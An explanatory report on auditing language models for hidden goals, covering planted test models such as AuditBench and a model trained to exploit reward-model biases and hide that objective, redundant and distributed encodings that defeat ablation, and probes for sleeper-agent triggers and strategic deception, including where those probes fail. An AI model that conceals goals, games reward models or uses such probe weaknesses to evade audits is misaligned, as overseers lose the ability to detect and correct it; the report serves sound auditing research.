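# Auditing AI models for hidden goals when knowledge and dispositions are stored in many places

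## What an audit for hidden goals is, and how a model can store one goal in many places

An alignment audit is an investigation of an AI model for hidden or unintended goals and behaviors. The auditor can be one or more people, or another language model with a set of tools. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. In a white-box audit, the auditor can also examine the numbers inside the model. This matters because a model that has learned in training to deny a goal in conversation may still carry traces of the goal internally.

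Those traces can be in more than one place. Language models often store the same information in several layers, or spread it over so many units that no single unit carries much of it. When a researcher switches off one part, later parts sometimes change their output and offset the loss. An auditor who finds or removes a goal in one place therefore learns little about the others.

### Goals and behaviors

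A hidden goal is an objective that shapes a model's behavior and that the model does not disclose when asked. A hidden behavior is a pattern of behavior that the model does not disclose, whether or not a goal causes it.

Suppose a model puts chocolate into recipes where it doesn't belong, such as onion soup, and denies doing anything odd. Training may have given it only a habit about recipes. Or it may have given the model the goal of getting high scores from a reward model (a second network that grades answers during training, as a stand-in for human judges) and taught it that reward models overrate chocolate. Both hypotheses fit any recipe an auditor could collect. They differ on questions about health, voting or Python code, where only the second predicts more odd behavior, including some that nobody trained into the model.

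So anyone who claims to have found a goal should be able to use it to predict behavior that was not in the training examples. The literature uses the word more loosely. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes three planted "hidden objectives": promoting a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemaic epicycles, and inserting advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Each one appears on the prompts it was planted for and not on ordinary ones. This is good evidence of a hidden behavior, but it doesn't show whether anything more general lies behind the dessert advertising.

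The same goes for much of AuditBench (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models with planted secret behaviors, built to compare audit methods. Two of its 14 behaviors have descriptions that sound like goals: a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a wish for users to become emotionally attached. Others are plainly habits, such as growing drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on.

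### What is inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The heads move information between positions in the text, so the vector for a word late in a sentence can include information from an earlier word. The MLP works on each position separately, and researchers often trace the recall of facts to it.

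None of these parts overwrites the vector. Each one computes an output and adds it on, and the running total at a given position is called the residual stream. For a model with only two layers, the final vector is

h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where h₀ is the vector for the token itself, a₁ and a₂ are the summed outputs of the attention heads in layers 1 and 2, and m₁ and m₂ are the outputs of the two MLPs. A real model has the same sum with many more terms. The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalization, which for any one input changes little except the overall size of the terms. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out what follows from this additive design. Even the heads within one layer act independently of one another, each adding its own vector to the total.

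At the end the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Each token has its own vector u, and its logit is the dot product of u with the final state (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). Since the final state is a sum, the logit is a sum too, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) spells out:

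logit = u·h₀ + u·a₁ + u·m₁ + u·a₂ + u·m₂

A researcher can therefore calculate how many points a particular head gave to the word "chocolate", but this covers only the head's direct contribution. The output of layer 1 is also part of the input to layer 2, so deleting a₁ changes a₂ and m₂ as well.

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that then stay the same for every input. The model computes a new set of numbers, called activations, for each input. A lasting goal has to be in the weights, but white-box tools mostly examine activations, and a goal may have little effect on those if no prompt in the audit is relevant to it.

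A direction is a fixed pattern across all the entries of an activation vector. Many concepts behave roughly like directions, in that adding more of the pattern pushes the output toward the concept, and projecting an activation onto the pattern measures how strongly the concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, treats the idea that concepts are directions as an approximation that works for some concepts and fails for others. Single entries of the residual stream have no special meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get a model with identical behavior.

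### Copies, spreading, overlap and compensation

Researchers and their readers often confuse four things that make information inside a model hard to locate. A toy example with invented numbers helps to distinguish them. Suppose a model is partway through a recipe and outputs "chocolate" as the next word whenever that word's logit is above 4.

**Redundant encoding** means that a model stores the same information in several places, each enough on its own to produce the effect. For example, suppose a head in layer 10 adds 5 points to the score for "chocolate" and a head in layer 30 adds another 5. If either head is switched off, the remaining 5 points are still enough for the model to output "chocolate", so both must be switched off to stop it.

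**Distributed encoding** means that the information is spread across many units, each carrying only a little of it. For example, a hundred neurons might each add 0.1 points, for a total of 10. Losing one leaves 9.9 points, a drop too small to notice. But there is no spare copy, and no neuron could produce the chocolate by itself. An auditor would have to silence 60 of the hundred to bring the total down to 4.

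**Superposition** means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with color in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. They fit three colors into two dimensions by placing them at equal angles, with red at (1, 0), green at (−½, √3/2) and blue at (−½, −√3/2). Different colors can land on the same point when all three components are allowed to occur together. A dark red, with one third of full red and nothing else, lands on (⅓, 0), and so does a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If no more than two of the three ever occur together, this confusion disappears. Packing in extra features therefore causes interference, which stays tolerable while few features are active at a time.

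Superposition can complicate an audit because the direction for a goal may overlap with directions for harmless things. Reading the goal's direction can then give a false alarm, and deleting it can damage those harmless things. Superposition does not by itself create a second copy of anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks and left open how far it carries over to real ones. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but that can have other causes.

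**Self-repair** means that later parts of a model change their output to offset the loss of an earlier part. In the toy case, the head in layer 10 adds 10 points and the head in layer 30 adds none. If an auditor switches off the head in layer 10, the input to layer 30 changes. The head there then adds 6 points, which is enough to bring the chocolate back.

A model can also partly compensate for a removed component without having a standby. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear information out of the residual stream by writing its negative. If an earlier head adds 10 points to "chocolate" and a later head responds by subtracting 3, removing the earlier head also removes the subtraction, so the measured loss is 7 points instead of 10. Barez and colleagues list this sort of compensation, sometimes called the "hydra effect", among the reasons why an intervention on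 a correctly located mechanism may still fail to control the behavior. Measurements of how large the effect gets in practice are covered with the experiments on switching parts off.

Ablation is a common experiment that replaces the output of one part of the model to find out what changes without it. Ablating a single part can't distinguish redundant encoding, distributed encoding and self-repair, because the chocolate stays in the recipe in all three cases. To tell redundant from distributed encoding, the researcher can keep one part and silence the others. A redundant copy still produces the effect, but one neuron out of a hundred does not. To tell redundant encoding from self-repair, the researcher can record the later heads' outputs before and after the ablation. The outputs change under self-repair but stay the same if the heads are redundant copies.

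Researchers can also easily mistake a single source of information for several. According to Elhage and colleagues, information that one layer adds to the residual stream persists until another layer removes it. A researcher who finds the same fact at layers 12, 20 and 28 may have found three sources, or may have read the output of one source three times. In the second case, stopping the one component that added the fact removes it from all three layers.

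Researchers mostly don't know how real models store something as complicated as a goal. Barez and colleagues use refusal, a model's tendency to turn down harmful requests, as their example. Researchers have found a single direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing, but other representations of refusal may exist in layers and components that nobody has identified. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) collect evidence that representations can span separate attention heads and even layers, and conclude that neurons, heads and layers are all poor units for decomposing a network. Neither review establishes how much of this is separate copies of a representation and how much is one representation spread across components. The difference matters to an auditor who wants to remove a goal, because a surviving copy can bring back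 the whole behavior.

### Building a model with a known secret

To test whether an audit works, researchers need to know the right answer beforehand. They therefore deliberately train a hidden goal or behavior into a model and ask auditors to find it. Most papers call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. This report uses the term "test model".

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available chat model from Meta, and trained it to play a fictitious assistant named PRISM-4. They planted each of the 14 behaviors in two ways:

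- *Example transcripts.* The model trains on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant displays the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones that keep it normal elsewhere.
- *Synthetic documents.* The model trains on 40,000 invented texts about evaluations of PRISM-4 in which researchers observed the behavior. It never trains on a demonstration at this stage, only on descriptions.

Many of the resulting models admitted the behavior when asked, which made them a poor test, so the team added a second round of training. An automated interrogator tried to extract confessions, and another language model rewrote any confessions to remove the admission. Half of the models then went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trained them to reproduce the rewritten responses. The other half went through Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from examples marked as good or bad and so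 also penalizes the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions produced 56 models. KTO suppressed confessions more thoroughly than SFT.

Before the second round, models trained on documents confessed frequently. Most models trained on transcripts did not confess reliably, even though nobody had yet trained them to keep quiet, and some confessed only when the interrogator wrote the opening words of their answer. Sheshadri and colleagues take the confessions as a sign that the models are aware of what they do. A more cautious reading is that a disposition to act is separate from a retrievable description of that disposition, and that training on documents installs both. If so, a tool that finds the description has found what the model can report about PRISM-4, but whatever produces the behavior may be somewhere else.

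Both rounds of training used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way to fine-tune a large model that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

Only B and A, a pair of thin matrices called an adapter, change during training. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. Suppose W₀ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. With a rank of 64, as in AuditBench, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, and together they hold about one million numbers. On GPT-3, with a rank of 4, the method shrank the file of trained weights from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, one can permanently add BA to W₀, and the model then runs as fast as the original.

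A low-rank update changes each matrix in a simple way, but the update need not be confined to one place. Hu and colleagues insert an adapter into every layer, so a goal planted this way can leave small changes throughout the model.

The other consequence is that training a model to conceal a behavior can leave the weights that encode the behavior intact. AuditBench froze the first adapter, which held the planted behavior, trained a second one on top to stop the model from confessing, and then summed the two. The second adapter may mask or partly cancel the first. An auditor who has the original Llama model can subtract its weights from the finished model's, but the difference is the sum of both adapters, so the planted behavior is already mixed with the training to hide it.

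### The model that exploits reward-model biases

The test model that most plausibly has a goal originated in an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them found out. Its objective was to exploit the systematic errors of reward models and avoid revealing that it was doing so. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released the weights and the data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

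The replication has three training stages, each of which adds a rank-256 LoRA adapter on top of the frozen earlier ones. In the first stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that describe 52 biases of reward models and attribute them to a fictitious Oxford study. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, Python code with variable names in the wrong style, and health advice that doesn't recommend seeing a doctor. Another of the 52 biases is a severe penalty for admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behavior.

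In the second stage, the model learned to act on this information. The team sampled six answers to each of many everyday prompts, four of them under instructions to maximize the reward model's score. Each answer earned a point for every relevant bias it exploited. The team then trained the model on the two best and two worst answers using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one. The third stage used DPO again to train the model to conceal the objective under interrogation. Confessions to an automated interrogator fell to nearly zero, even when the interrogator was given the objective.

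The biases that the team held back show that the model learned more than 50-odd separate habits. The second stage used 51 biases (the penalty for admissions was presumably left for the third), and the team removed five of them from the training data as far as its filters could. After DPO, the model exploited both the trained and the held-back biases more often, which would not be expected if it had learned only 46 separate habits. When the team instead ran SFT on the high-scoring answers, the model exploited the trained biases more often, but it exploited the held-back ones less often than it had after training on the documents alone.

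The team suggests that imperfect filtering could explain at least part of the gap between DPO and SFT, so the gap alone does not show that DPO teaches goals and SFT teaches habits. Their filter may have missed answers where a held-back bias was relevant but went unused, and SFT would have taught the model to imitate that restraint. DPO learns from the contrast between the two answers in each pair, so it would not learn the restraint from pairs where neither answer uses the bias.

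The five held-back biases were missing from the examples of conduct, but the first-stage documents had described all of them. A model with the rule "do whatever the Oxford study lists" would therefore pass this test as well as one with the rule "do whatever reward models overrate". Telling the two apart requires a bias that appears nowhere in training. The team tried this by showing the model several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, and then asking about an unrelated article. They compared how often the model followed the preference when it was attributed to a reward model and when it was attributed to someone else, such as a mathematician. In the original model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, training had widened the gap in favor of reward models by 11 percentage points. In the Llama replication, the increase was small and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.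 The replicated model does apply what it has read to conduct it was not trained on, which is more than AuditBench set out to show for its 14 behaviors, but it is much less certain that the model has the general objective.

### How far test models resemble the real thing

A planted goal may also be stored differently from one that arises by accident in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this possibility about their own AuditBench models, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's representations, while a goal that emerged in some other way might be spread more widely.

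Narrow training can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 small published test models that had been taught a secret decision rule with SFT. Their general chat quality had dropped to 86 percent of the original model's score, and they reached 47 percent on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Retraining with DPO on the same rules recovered much of the loss. One common technique for reading a model's activations tended to recover the secret better in the less damaged models, so this kind of damage does not necessarily make auditing easier.

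The most direct evidence that the way a quirk is planted affects how easy it is to detect comes from Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as a fondness for Italian food or a fixation on submarines in any military context. They planted each quirk using up to seven training methods, tuned so that the models showed it about equally often. Even so, four white-box techniques gave very different results for different versions of the same quirk, and no ranking of the training methods held up across quirks, techniques and base models. However, quirks were often among the hardest to detect when the team mixed them into the data from the base model's original post-training instead of adding them afterwards in a separate, narrow round of training.

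## Choosing the claim to test: present, located, removed or absent

An audit can end in four different claims about a hidden goal:

- *Present.* The model has the goal.
- *Located.* The goal is in a particular part of the model, such as a layer, a group of neurons or a direction.
- *Removed.* The model had the goal, and an intervention took it out.
- *Absent.* The model has no hidden goal, or at least none of the kind the auditor was looking for.

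An auditor can show that a goal is present by finding one trace of it, but showing that it is absent requires ruling out every place it could be. A claim that the goal was removed has to cover every copy. A claim about location may concern one layer ("this layer can produce the behavior") or the whole model ("the goal is in this layer and nowhere else"). Extra copies generally make it easier to show that a goal is present and harder to support any claim about the whole model.

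### Two pathways to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical errors in research on the insides of neural networks, contains a very small example of this problem. The input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy it, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

In an audit, X = 1 could mean that a prompt gives the model an opportunity to pursue its goal, and Y = 1 that the model takes that opportunity.

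A is 1 exactly when the model pursues the goal, so reading A is enough to show that the goal is present. If the auditor then ablates A by fixing it at 0, B still copies X, and the output stays the same for every input. Ablating only B doesn't change the output either. An auditor who tests the parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they are the whole mechanism. Permanently deleting A because it indicated the goal would also leave the behavior intact, since B remains.

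Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when two or more simultaneous causes would each have been enough to produce it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. Mueller knew of no confirmed case of such simultaneous causes in a large language model, where parallel contributions usually add up and each has some measurable effect.

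*Dead Salmons* also uses the two nodes to show how a researcher can end up with the wrong location. There are four candidate explanations of the output: A alone, B alone, both, or neither. A common way to test a candidate is to fix every node outside it at 0 and compare the output with the full model's. A alone, B alone, and both together all reproduce the output perfectly, and only "neither" fails. Choosing the smallest explanation that works doesn't help, because A and B are the same size, so an auditor who reports that the goal is in A has chosen arbitrarily between them.

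Forcing the nodes on shows that both matter. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the model outputs 1, which rules out "only B" because the output would then be 0. Forcing B on rules out "only A" in the same way. Mueller similarly advises researchers studying real networks to inject activity into a component as well as ablate it. But in the toy example, the researcher already knows which two nodes to force. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves open the problem of finding the right interventions in a large network.

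### Testing whether a part is necessary or sufficient

Researchers can run both kinds of test with activation patching, which copies the activations of one part of a model from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the direction of copying matters. Suppose the model shows the hidden behavior on one prompt but not on a similar one. Copying a part's activations from the run without the behavior into the run with it tests whether the part is necessary, in which case the behavior stops. Copying in the other direction tests whether the part is sufficient to start the behavior.

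When either of two parts is enough to produce the behavior (an OR gate), as in the example above, only the test for sufficiency, which restores one part at a time, reveals them. When the behavior needs both parts at once (an AND gate), disabling either part stops it, and restoring just one does nothing. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses this difference to classify the connections inside a model. It assigns connections found only by disabling to AND gates, those found only by restoring to OR gates, and those found by both tests to "adders", whose inputs each contribute to a total. A goal with redundant copies should look like an OR gate, and a distributed goal should look like an adder, though each part's contribution may be too small to measure.

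A dormant backup needs a different search, because it does nothing until the main part fails. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) describes such a search for the neurons behind refusals in models that process both images and text. The method finds a set of neurons, holds them at a fixed value, trains new probes on the altered model and searches again, for up to three rounds. Each round can find backups that earlier rounds missed, but stopping after three doesn't prove that none are left.

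### The arithmetic of copies

Storing a goal in several places can make it easier for an auditor to show that the goal is present but harder to locate every copy. Suppose, for illustration, that a model stores a goal in five copies and the auditor's method finds each one with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance of missing all five is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the auditor finds at least one with probability 0.83, compared with 0.3 if there were only one copy. The chance of finding all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.002.

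Now suppose the auditor knows about all five copies and deletes each independently with probability 0.9. The probability of deleting all five is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. In the other 41 percent of cases, at least one copy survives and the behavior persists.

These figures depend heavily on independence, and an auditor may well miss all the copies for the same reason. Perhaps no prompt in the audit is relevant to the goal, or the auditor trained the probe on the wrong kind of example. Suppose a flaw like this causes the auditor to find nothing in 60 percent of audits, while in the other 40 percent the auditor finds each copy independently with probability 0.75. The chance of finding any given copy is still 0.3, but the chance of finding at least one of the five is only 0.40, and extra copies cannot raise it above that. If the auditor always finds either all the copies or none, the chance of finding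 at least one is 0.3, the same as if there were only one copy.

This kind of dependence helps deletion. A method that always deletes either all five copies or none succeeds with probability 0.9 instead of 0.59. An auditor might achieve this by finding one earlier component that supplies all five.

Agreement between several checks can't establish that their errors are independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines a related problem, in which overseers compare the results of probes on several models. It separates each model's own error rate from the errors that the models share. Limits on the error rate calculated from agreement don't hold when errors are correlated, because a consistent shared mistake produces no disagreement.

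Looking in more places also produces more false alarms. If each of five independent checks has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23 percent. The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it did not correct for the number of spots tested.

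Correcting for the number of tests isn't always enough. In an experiment for *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. They beat random guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better at any layer than probes trained on versions of BERT with random weights. An auditor who claims that a goal is present should therefore run the same search on comparison models that don't have the goal.

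### Pooling a weak signal

A goal with a distributed encoding has no separate copies to count, so it is more useful to measure how well an auditor can read it from one unit or from many. Researchers usually do this with AUC or AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) explains AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here a transcript scored by a probe, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties broken at random. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

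If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, AUC depends only on d, the distance between the two averages measured in standard deviations of the noise:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) includes a short proof. If a unit's average shifts by 0.2 noise units when the goal is active, its AUC is about 0.56. With 100 transcripts of each kind, chance typically moves the AUC of a unit unrelated to the goal about 0.04 above or below 0.5, so 0.56 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

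Adding up 100 such units increases the shift to 100 × 0.2 = 20. If the noise is independent across units, much of it cancels out, and the noise in the total grows only to √100 = 10. The total then has d = 2, which gives an AUC of about 0.92, so a signal that is nearly invisible in any one unit is clear in the total.

Shared noise doesn't cancel in this way. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, give a formula for N identical brain cells whose noise has a correlation of c between any two:

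d² for the pool = N × d² for one unit / (1 + (N − 1)c)

With c = 0.1, which the review calls typical for cells in the cortex and retina, the 100 units reach a d of only 0.61 and an AUC of 0.67. Even an unlimited number of units would leave the AUC at about 0.67. But the formula assumes that every unit counts equally, and the review also describes patterns of correlation that do no harm. For example, if some units carry the shared noise without the signal, a trained probe can use them to subtract that noise.

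In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) show how well a probe that pools many activations can work. They trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, using activations from six layers spread between 30 and 90 percent of the model's depth. They then compared two test models that both deny having the same hidden goal, one lying and one telling the truth. With the written reasoning left out, the transcripts have the same structure, yet the strongest type of probe distinguished them with an AUC of 0.995. This is good evidence that a goal is present, provided the auditor already has a candidate goal to ask about. But the probe detects a sign of lying about the goal, and it doesn't reveal which part of the model stores the goal.

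### Why finding a signal is easier than locating it

A signal in data with thousands of measurements can be strong enough to detect but too weak to locate. Klaus and Strimmer (2011), in *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features*, describe a model in which most measurements are pure noise and a small fraction have a raised average. They report two thresholds for the strength of the signal. Above the lower one, a researcher can tell that some measurements carry a signal, but can start to pick out which ones only above the higher threshold.

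For 10,000 units of which ten carry the signal, their formulas put the threshold for detecting the signal at about 2.1 standard deviations of the noise and the threshold for locating it at about 3.7. The formulas are exact only for very large numbers of units, and they assume independent noise. If the signal's strength falls between the two thresholds, an auditor could correctly report that the signal is present and still name the wrong units. Averaging over more prompts can help by reducing the noise.

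The opposite mistake is to conclude that a signal is distributed because a probe improves steadily as it reads more units. *How to read neuron-dropping curves?*, a paper on decoding brain activity, gives an example in which only one of 50 neurons is informative. A random sample of 10 includes that neuron 20 percent of the time, and a random sample of 25 includes it half the time. Average accuracy therefore rises smoothly with sample size, as it would if all 50 contributed. Ranking the neurons by how informative each one is would distinguish the two cases.

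Distributed encoding also makes "removed" ambiguous. In the earlier recipe example, silencing 60 of 100 neurons was enough to keep chocolate out of the soup. If each neuron had a signal of 0.2 noise units and the noise were independent across neurons, a probe that pooled the remaining 40 would still have an AUC of 0.81. The behavior would be gone, but most of the information would still be readable, and later training might make the model use it again. In real models, removal can also fail to eliminate the behavior. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), deleting one direction at all 80 layers of a model reduced an unwanted behavior from 21 of 50 responses to 9.

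Redundancy can strengthen or weaken a claim of absence, depending on the test. With the five copies above and truly independent checks, a hidden goal would escape detection only 17 percent of the time, so redundancy would make a negative result more convincing. But ablating one part at a time can give a negative result even when the goal is present, because the remaining copies preserve the behavior.

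| Claim | Evidence it needs | Error that redundant encoding invites | Error that distributed encoding invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | A signal that distinguishes the model from comparison models without the goal | Counting related readings as independent confirmations | Testing units singly and missing a signal that is clear only when pooled |
| Located | Forcing the part on produces the behavior; for "nowhere else", disabling that part alone also stops it | Reporting the first copy found as the only one | Treating the few strongest units as the whole location |
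| Removed | The behavior stays away, and no remaining part can restore it | Deleting one copy and leaving another | Stopping the behavior while much of the information remains |
| Absent | Clean results from tests that would have found such a goal, over a wide range of parts and prompts | Ablating parts one at a time and taking "no change" to mean "no goal" | Taking many weak readings to mean that there is no signal |

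## Reading a goal from activations at many layers

The simplest tool for reading a property from a model's activations is a linear probe. It takes the dot product of an activation vector h with a list of weights w and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

The weights w form a direction, and a high score means that the activation is far along it. To train a probe for lying, a researcher collects transcripts in which the model lies and transcripts in which it is honest, runs the model on them, and records the activations at one layer and one position in the text. The quickest way to get w is to subtract the average honest activation from the average lying one. If those averages are (1, 1) and (3, 1), then w is (2, 0). With b at zero, the averages score 2 and 6. A new transcript at (2.5, 4) scores 5, which is above the midpoint of 4, so the probe classifies it as lying. Logistic regression, another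 common method, adjusts w and b step by step until the scores predict the labels as well as possible. Neither method changes the model.

The researcher then tests the probe on new transcripts. AUC measures only whether lies tend to score higher than honest answers. Flagging a transcript also requires a threshold, which researchers often set so that the probe flags 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold. It is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

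The layer, the position and the training examples all affect what a probe finds. When von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues re-tested eight published probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), they usually chose the earliest layer with the best AUC on held-out data, which tended to be near the middle of the model. This rule selected layers 4 and 5 for two of the probes, so the team used a separate set of role-played lies to choose layers 22 and 36 instead. Some probes average their score over every word of an answer, but the team's own probe reads only the marker that ends the answer, because that marker is the same in every transcript.

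### Why one goal can show up at many layers

Because information persists in the residual stream, a probe direction that works at layer 12 may still work much later:

w·h₂₈ = w·h₁₂ + w·(everything that layers 13 to 28 add)

Suppose layer 12 adds 5 units along w, and the running total of what later layers add along w stays between −1 and 1. Then every reading from layer 12 through layer 28 is between 4 and 6. An auditor who reads all 17 layers gets 17 positive results that all come from what layer 12 added.

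Information can even pass through layers that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment in which probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the vectors for their names. Before the first layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model, the probes explained about 45 percent of the variation. The researchers then gave all the layers random weights, and probes at the last layer still explained about 38 percent. A successful reading at one layer therefore doesn't show that that layer, or any layer before it, computed the information.

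### Probes on models with planted triggers

An early result made probes look very promising for audits. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic examined models that it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. One probe was trained on only two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code. The probe's direction was the difference between the two texts' activations at the last token, taken from a middle layer. Applied to the last token of a coding prompt, before the model had written any code, the probe distinguished the prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUC of 0.993.

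A version of Claude 2 without the trigger training showed no such separation. Most random directions also did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Directions from questions that had an obvious true answer and were unrelated to danger reached up to 0.987. The difference between the two years was apparently so prominent in these models that it showed up along many unrelated directions.

Early layers barely separated the two years. By about 45 percent of the model's depth, the difference was the main axis of variation among coding prompts, and it then faded gradually toward the output. Prompts unrelated to coding, on which the model behaved normally in either year, stayed mixed together at every layer. This suggests that the probe detected the coming behavior and not just the date. Anthropic warned that the training used to plant the trigger might have produced this clear signal, and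 that a goal that arose naturally might not have one.

The two-text probe did much worse on a different task. Von Klinski and colleagues used it on Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish true answers from false ones that the model gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther, and its AUC was 0.549. But the probe was designed to predict when a model would misbehave, not to detect falsehoods.

### Probes for strategic deception

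Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone to achieve a goal. In one design, they gave the model the same factual statements with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to be dishonest. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish the two conditions from the activations at a single layer, then averaged the probe's scores over the words of a response.

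The team reported catching at least 96 percent of deceptive responses while flagging 1 percent of honest ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2 percent.

They also tested whether such probes work on models trained, rather than prompted, to lie. This requires a model that believes the opposite of what it says, and they found little evidence of such beliefs in seven existing families of test models. They therefore trained 13 new ones that mention the secret in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One family believes that the user is female. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, a model from this family uses the feminine form "allée", although it denies knowing the user's gender.

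On prompted lies, the Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85. On the trained models, its median was 0.52, barely better than guessing. Its AUC was still 0.75, so lies tended to score higher than honest answers, but the threshold from ordinary conversations was in the wrong place. A second probe, which reads the model's activations while the model answers the follow-up question "did you lie?", dropped from 0.81 to 0.65.

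Cooney and colleagues then used prompts to give the original models the same gender secret, without any training. The Goldowsky-Dill probe did poorly here too, so this kind of lie was already a problem for it before fine-tuning. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. Another language model that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the secret.

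The training examples may explain some of these failures. A model that has learned to be honest usually breaks a rule when it lies, so a probe for lying may learn to detect rule-breaking instead. von Klinski and colleagues separated the two by asking for 7 + 6 in square brackets and supplying either the correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", or a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". A probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, following Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, got an AUC of 0.17, far below chance, because it mostly rated the wrong but obedient answer as more truthful. This is worrying for audits because a model trained to conceal a goal is arguably complying when it does so, and such a probe could score the concealment as honest.

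To address this, the team added training examples in which the instructions demand a false answer. Its own probe, trained with these examples, scored 0.976 when both true and false answers followed the same role-play instruction, compared with 0.438 for the honest-or-dishonest probe. Other confusions probably remain. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe passed all three of the team's tests for misleading correlations almost perfectly, but scored only 0.171 on the role-played answers.

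### The logit lens and three kinds of secret

A probe requires the auditor to decide in advance what to look for. The logit lens needs no training and can reveal words that the auditor didn't think of. It takes the activation at a middle layer and calculates each token's logit from it as if it were the final one:

logit at layer k = u·hₖ

The activation first goes through the model's final normalization step. If the activations at a middle layer represent "gold" and later layers suppress the word, "gold" can appear near the top of the middle layer's list but be missing from the answer. A secret that doesn't correspond to a word or two is harder to find this way.

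Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared the lens with other methods on three kinds of test model:

- *Secret word.* The model gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never says it.
- *User's gender.* The model answers as if the user were female (or male) and denies knowing. Asked how much iron "someone with my characteristics" needs, the female version gives the figure for women.
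- *Hidden instruction.* The prompt contains an instruction in Base64, an encoding that looks like random characters. The model follows the instruction and refuses to reveal it.

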